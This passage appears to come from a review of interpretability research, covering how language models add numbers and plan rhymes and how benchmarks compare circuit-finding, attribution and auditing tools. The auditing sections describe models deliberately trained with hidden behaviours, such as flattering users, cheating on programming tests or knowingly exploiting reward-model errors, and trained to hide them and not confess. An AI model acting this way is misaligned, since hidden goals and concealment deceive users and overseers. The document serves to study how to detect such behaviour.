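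Researchers still disagree about whether the models follow an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues say that they don't, and that waves are only part of the mechanism. A difference in the models studied can't explain the disagreement, because both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The issue is how regular the computation is. A pure Clock algorithm would treat every sum the same way, but neurons don't always follow the rules used to describe them, which suggests a less regular process. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves say that the Clock may be one of several methods, particularly in Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer. I think "algorithm" is a fair word for the overall pattern in GPT-J, as long as it doesn't imply that every neuron fits that pattern neatly.

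In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) tested another algorithm, in which a model calculates each digit separately. They looked for MLP neurons that respond to the units, tens or hundreds, and then used interchange interventions. With 347 + 231 = 578 as the base and 261 + 512 = 773 as the source, patching the units neurons should produce 573. For addition in Llama 3 8B, such patches produced the predicted answer in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. On average, 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer belonged to at least one of these three groups.

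Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristics are fragments of these digit groups. For example, a neuron for even results was in the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. This was a small exploratory check, but it makes the accounts seem more compatible.

The digit account has trouble with 36 + 59. Adding the digits separately gives 85, so something has to turn the 8 into a 9. The main experiments used only sums without carries, which avoided this problem. When Baeumel and colleagues patched in units from a sum with a carry, the units digit usually changed but the tens digit didn't increase, so they concluded that the model handles carrying elsewhere. Sutter and colleagues later found a carry direction in Llama 3.1 8B, but it turned out to be a parasite feature. Perhaps there is no separate carry, because a rough estimate of the whole sum already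 includes the extra ten.

Other evidence complicates this explanation. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that when models add several numbers, their activations for the same answer digit fall into separate groups depending on the incoming carry. So the activations contain information about the carry, though the models may not use it. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined mistakes on long sums by Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most came from misaligning the numbers or from carrying incorrectly in borderline cases, such as carrying a 1 when the digits add up to only 9. An imprecise estimate could cause the borderline errors, but so could an unreliable carrying step.

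Some comparisons aren't possible. Llama 3 produces a number like 95 as one token, while Gemma 2 produces the 9 before the 5 and so has to account for any carry in advance. The same prompt therefore gives the two models different tasks. Outside researchers can't check whether Claude 3.5 Haiku also represents numbers on a helix, because its weights aren't public.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it might have chosen "rabbit" before it began the line.

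*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this wouldn't count as backward planning.

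In Claude, the attribution graph showed evidence of both. At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later promoted the second line's final word and, through features for comparisons, the word "like". Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line that led up to "habit" instead. Lindsey and colleagues also replaced the planned words with "green" at each position, which affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

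The changes to the middle of the line are the strongest evidence of planning, because a feature that only made "rabbit" more likely at the end wouldn't explain them. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may lack features for some words, or the model may not always plan.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the carrot example on Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder. The autoencoder's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times, as well as a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that wasn't in the prompt. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then used the edited version to alter the activation, as in their experiment with even and odd numbers.

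With a strong enough edit, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the autoencoder may reconstruct it imperfectly. The experiment confirms that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme, but it is weaker evidence that the model writes towards a planned word, because "His hunger was like a" would suit a rabbit as well as a mouse.

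### Does planning depend on the size of the model?

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to study Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They started with a simpler task, completing "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to anticipate the next word. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Ablating the features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely. Amplifying them fivefold helped models that had wrongly chosen "a", even at 4 and 8 billion parameters.

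The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of the altered second line and had the model complete it while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about as often as when it completed its original second line, so the altered line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original did. The graphs suggest a simpler method, in which the model detects near the end of the second line that a rhyme is due and then attends to the first line.

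Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another, and added the difference at the last word or the line break. In Gemma 2 9B, this changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also gave each model only the second line of a couplet, without its final word, and asked it to complete the line. Every model restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, so Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal.

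The two studies disagree partly because they test for different things. A line can lead to its rhyme slightly more often than chance, but not as well as a carefully planned line would. However, Hanna and Ameisen's test could miss weak backward planning, because they pushed the model towards the new rhyme whichever line it was completing. The position of the change also matters, because changing the representation of the first line's last word is rather like changing the word itself. A model that attends to it later will produce the new rhyme without having planned anything.

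In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the two positions separately in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme word much better from the line break than from later positions. But when they patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma 3 27B used the information at the line break. In that model, the best patch at the line break produced the other rhyme 63% of the time. In all the other models, patching the last word had an effect, but patching the line break had almost none.

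They traced Gemma's use of the line break to five attention heads that carry the rhyme there from the last word. These heads accounted for about 90% of the effect of the best patch. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use the line break in a similar way, so the difference between it and most of the open models may not be just a product of the methods. But Maar and colleagues point out that nobody can independently reproduce the Claude result. The success rates of 70%, 63%, 50% and 40% aren't comparable, because the researchers changed different things in different poems and models.

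### The two cases side by side

The rows on causal tests include any experiment that patches in a proposed representation and checks for a predicted change, even if the researchers didn't specify a complete causal model. Claude's explanation of how it adds is the only conversational evidence in the two cases.

| Case and approach | What it showed | What it needed from the researcher | What it could not show |
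|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: attribution graph | Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit | A trained transcoder, and labels and groups for the features | Whether the missing parts of the graph contain a carry |
| Addition: neuron circuit | A small share of neurons, most of which follow simple rules, does most of the work | A list of rules to look for | How regular the overall method is |
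| Addition: causal tests | GPT-J uses a helix, and Llama 3 8B can change one digit separately | A proposed representation or algorithm | How GPT-J combines two helices, or how Llama 3 8B handles carries |
| Addition: the model's own account | Claude can describe the school method | A question | How Claude got the answer |
| Rhyme: attribution graph | A planned word shapes the whole line in Claude 3.5 Haiku | A trained transcoder, labels, and a choice of words to inject | Whether Claude plans when no planned word appears in the graph |
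| Rhyme: causal tests | Gemma 3 27B uses the rhyme information at the line break, but the other models tested hardly do | Pairs of couplets and positions to patch | Whether the information shapes the words before the rhyme |
| Rhyme: autoencoder description | Claude Opus 4.6 represents "rabbit" at the line break, and editing the description can change the rhyme | A reader who can pick out recurring themes and write the edit | How the plan arises and which later components use it |

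## Which approach does best when the right answer is known?

For addition and rhyming, researchers could only compare the approaches with one another, because nobody knew in advance how the models worked. In some newer tests, the right answer is known. Researchers either train a behaviour into a model and see which methods help to uncover it, or measure the effect of a change and see which methods predicted it.

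### Locating circuits and variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with one track for circuits and another for causal variables. The tasks include indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small and three newer models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

A circuit's faithfulness depends on how many edges it keeps, so the circuit track tests a range of sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One of its two scores is the area between the resulting faithfulness curve and perfect faithfulness, so lower is better. If faithfulness rises steadily from 0 with no edges to 1 with 10% of the edges, and stays there, the area is a triangle of ½ × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05. Random circuits score about 0.7.

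EAP-IG did best on average, with scores from 0.00 to 0.22, where lower is better. Methods that select whole components did much worse, because each component adds all its outgoing edges to the circuit. EAP-IG only estimates what patching measures, so it is more surprising that patching every edge scored 0.02 on indirect objects in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Patching was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. It also tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

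These scores measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's preference for the right answer. They can't show whether the circuit is correct, because nobody knows the correct circuit for these models. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained a fifth model to contain a known circuit for indirect objects, and checked how often each method ranked a true edge above a false one. The rate was 71% for EAP-IG, 73% for plain EAP and 81% for a slower variant of EAP-IG. For real patching it was 28%, which is worse than random scores. This is only one model, but the result suggests that the best method for reproducing outputs isn't necessarily the best for recovering the mechanism.

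*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes later entries. One team combined the scores of several methods, and another discarded edges that helped in some samples of the data and hurt in others. Both did about as well as the best earlier methods on most of the tasks they entered, and sometimes slightly better. But the second team's method scored 0.45 on the colour questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where plain EAP scored 0.09. The results include no score for either method on the model with the known circuit.

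The causal variable track starts from a proposed algorithm and uses interchange interventions. For the colour questions, the algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer is third in the base input, with the letter C, and first in the source input, which uses different letters and labels its first choice R. Patching the position from the source into the base should make the model answer A, the first letter in the base, while patching the letter should make it answer R. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

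| Variable | DAS | Raw entries of the activation | Sparse autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer | 91% | 73% | 65% | 68% |
| Continent of a city | 83% | 80% | 72% | 62% |
| Carry in addition | 65% | 58% | 55% | 45% |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) had an advantage because it learned new directions from the algorithm's predictions, while the other methods could only choose among existing units. Still, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the raw entries, although they are supposed to be better units.

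The methods may score low on the carry because the models have no carry variable to find. Arad and colleagues report that adding non-linear functions to DAS during training raised the best score for a city's country from 64% to 79%, but left the carry score at 65%. They share Sutter and colleagues' concern that such a flexible map may compute the variable itself rather than find it in the model.

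### Models that explain themselves, and models that don't

Suppose an interpretability tool helps someone discover that a model recommends only red cars. If asking the model would have revealed this, the discovery is weak evidence that anyone needs the tool. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*.

They also prove a limit on how much a tool can improve predictions of a model's decision. The baseline is the best possible prediction from some examples, the model's explanation and the new input. Adding the tool's output raises accuracy by at most the square root of half the extra information that the output carries about the decision (in nats, where one bit is 0.69 nats). An output that carries no extra information adds no accuracy, however detailed it looks. Otherwise, the limit isn't very restrictive. It allows a gain of five percentage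 points from only about 0.007 bits of extra information, and a yes/no decision can hold a whole bit.

To control for the confounder, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to follow hidden decision rules. Each model saw ten facts about a case, such as a car's price and colour, and answered yes or no using a random decision tree that depended on one to four of those facts. A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third learned to give a false rule based on other facts, and a third learned no explanation.

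A language model then saw ten cases with the studied model's decisions, and the output of at most one tool, and wrote a rule. A second language model applied this rule to 90 new cases. To get the studied model's own explanation, the researchers started its reply with its decision and the word "because". The table gives the accuracy on the new cases, with a margin of error of about two points.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
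|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model to explain itself works at least as well as any method that examines its internals, provided the explanation is truthful. Otherwise, gradient-based attribution is best, adding roughly 3 to 5 points. Its advantage is larger at identifying which facts matter. On a score that combines missed and wrongly included facts, RelP reached 78.4% without explanations, compared with 61.6% for the ten decisions alone. But someone who knows that price matters still doesn't know the cut-off, and with four relevant facts, every method's accuracy on new cases fell to about 60%.

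Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that tried decision trees consistent with the ten decisions, without looking inside the models. It scored 77.1% when there was no explanation and 78.5% when the explanation was false, the latter only 0.2 points behind RelP. The program had an advantage because it was limited to decision trees, and someone investigating an ordinary model couldn't assume that the rule had this form. Even so, RelP's gain is small enough that a good guess about the form of the rule helps nearly as much.

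To find out why most tools failed, the researchers examined what determined the importance each tool gave to a fact. With RelP, whether the fact was in the rule explained 56% of the variation in importance. With the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of the network directly into word scores, it explained only 2%, while which fact it was explained 47%. The logit lens mostly showed that the model was reading about a car's colour, and showed little about whether colour affected the decision.

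Pando was a harder test of circuit tracing than the Dallas example, where people interpreted the graph. In Pando, a language model had to interpret the tracer's output for ten cases. The result is therefore better evidence about automated use of attribution graphs than about what a patient researcher could learn from one.

### Searching for hidden behaviours

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and challenge investigators to find it. Three of four human teams succeeded in a 2025 game, but people can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

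The benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests or criticising AI regulation. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess to it, some more strongly than others. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

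With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tools were black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Success rose to 58.0% when the model continued plain text instead of answering as an assistant, to 53.2% when it wrote the user's next message, and to 51.6% when it was given the first words of its reply. In each case, a second language model wrote many different prompts. The techniques gave no improvement when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

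White-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, helped on the easiest targets, the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. Five such tools raised success on these models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly less successful. Steering the models towards honesty reduced success overall, to 22.3%, because models admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent. On the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

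Some failures occurred because the agent didn't use the evidence from its tools. For a model that cheated on programming tests, sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. It also complicates the comparison between white-box and black-box tools, since the black-box tools did well only when another model did much of the agent's work.

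Natural language autoencoders had more success in a different game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It was trained on invented documents about a study of 52 such errors, and learned to exploit most of them and hide why. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because reward models supposedly gave those recipes higher scores. An agent had to find the root cause of this behavior, which was that the model was knowingly exploiting documented errors.

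Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits but not what connected them, and they didn't help the agents. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the connection without access to the model's training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably achieved. This autoencoder sometimes described the chocolate as a known reward model bias. However, it didn't help the agents find significantly more habits. The agents also didn't need it when they could search just the early training data, because they quickly found the invented documents there.

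This result doesn't contradict AuditBench, which didn't include natural language autoencoders, but it comes from a single model. It also depended on the choice of layer, since an autoencoder trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which the earlier rules undervalued. The change was reasonable, but it makes comparison with previous games harder.

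### How the training of test models affects the results

A "model organism" is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to behave in a particular way. The term comes from biology, where it refers to species such as mice and fruit flies. If the training leaves unusual traces, a tool may rely on them and fail on a model that acquired the same behaviour naturally.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with 61 small models and three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They trained each quirk in up to seven ways, adjusting the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often across these methods. They then tried to detect the quirks with activation oracles, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and steering.

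How easily the tools detected a quirk varied greatly with the training method. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into data from the model's original training, often produced the models that were hardest to read, though models that had picked up a quirk by imitating another model were generally harder still. The other methods had no consistent order of difficulty, because the easiest one for one quirk or tool could be difficult for another. A tool's success on one kind of model organism is therefore weak evidence about other models with the same behaviour.

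Training can also make tools look worse than they are. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that Pando's models had lost some of their general ability. In a sample of 80 without explanation training, chat quality was 86% of the original Gemma's, and a language model could easily tell their reasoning from Gemma's. The researchers retrained these models on the same rules using a less damaging method. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered most. In 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens also worked better where chat quality was higher (a correlation of 0.61).

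Some of Pando's negative results may be due to damaged models, while some positive results in auditing games may be due to obvious traces. We can't simply correct for one bias, because the two work in opposite directions and affect each tool differently.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

One solution is to study behaviours that models already have. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system that collects such behaviours from real conversations. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, looks for something unexpected, and then edits the prompt to find the cause.

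In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code with a random-number function. In 26 of 30 responses, it said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names had evidently misled it.

Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could consult one of three tools up to five times. The table shows how often Opus 4.8 and two other models gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one (chance is 0.5).

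| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three models, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and with different numbers of tool calls. All four researchers had worked on the original activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want this outcome.

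The tools did improve some individual predictions and worsen others. In one conversation, Gemma had to name a channel on the streaming site Twitch and used "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would not change Gemma's answer.

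The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the causal link between them. The autoencoder's descriptions gave that link for only 0.6% of the true claims. This helps explain why the same tools do better on planted behaviours. A secret word stands out because it appears in the activations but nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, along with all the other possible causes.

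Karvonen and colleagues didn't allow interventions. The right answer to each claim is the result of editing the prompt, so a predictor that could edit prompts could just run the experiment. Changing activations would come close to doing the same. The rule is sensible, but it excludes steering, activation patching and interchange interventions, the methods best suited to establishing causes. All three tools also read activations at particular points and don't trace connections, so the result isn't evidence about circuits.

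Karvonen and colleagues also examined whether such tools are useful for suggesting hypotheses that researchers then test in other ways. They described the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian to older Claude models, and asked for their five best guesses at the cause. Opus 4.1's first guess was the actual cause, faulty translated training data, in nine of ten attempts. Opus 4.5 included it in its first three guesses in six of ten. A language model could therefore probably have suggested the cause from the behaviour alone.

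### Training a model to predict itself

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B their own conversations, asked each model whether a given edit would change its behavior, and trained it on the measured results. Both models became considerably better at predicting the effects of edits in new conversations, including some from a different source. They predicted these effects nearly as well as Opus 4.8, which had no such training.

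The improvement carried over to questions with hints. In one test, users asked who was in the wrong in a personal dispute and added their own opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of those where it didn't. The larger model predicted a change in only 11% of the cases where one occurred, up from none.

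When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. The models had apparently learned general facts about how a model behaves, which an outsider can learn too, so their accuracy doesn't mean that they learned to observe their own computation. Li, Guo and colleagues did find an advantage for self-explanation with the same pair of models, but on a narrower task.

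Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words was less successful. The explanations helped weak language models predict the effect of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently described specific edits that often wouldn't have worked. This is discouraging for people who question models in conversation, since they usually want an open-ended explanation.

### What the tests can and can't settle

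Most of these tests measure how well an explanation helps predict or identify a model's behaviour, which it can do without describing the computation. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that their models store decision trees internally, and CHIVE's explanations are explicitly about behaviour. By this standard, a perfect account of the indirect object circuit would be worthless if it didn't improve anyone's predictions. Only the *MIB* test that uses a model with a known circuit directly checks whether a method has found the right mechanism, and it covers one simple task.

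None of these comparisons tests what a person understands after a dialogue. *MIB* scores the methods with a formula, and in the others, language models read the tools' output and draw the conclusions. A person might learn more from an attribution graph than Pando's agents did, or might find a false description more convincing than Opus did.

The evidence favours predicting what a model will do by running it on edited prompts, which takes little compute and doesn't depend on the model's honesty. Asking the model is also effective if there is good reason to think its explanations are truthful. If neither method is enough, gradient-based attribution is the best-supported way to find which parts of the input matter.

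An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour should start with a large and varied set of prompts. A natural language autoencoder may then help explain what connects the behaviours, especially if the training data isn't available, though the evidence for this so far comes from one model. EAP-IG is a good first choice for finding the parts of a network behind a behaviour. DAS is the best-supported method for testing whether a network uses a proposed variable, provided that researchers also check for false variables.
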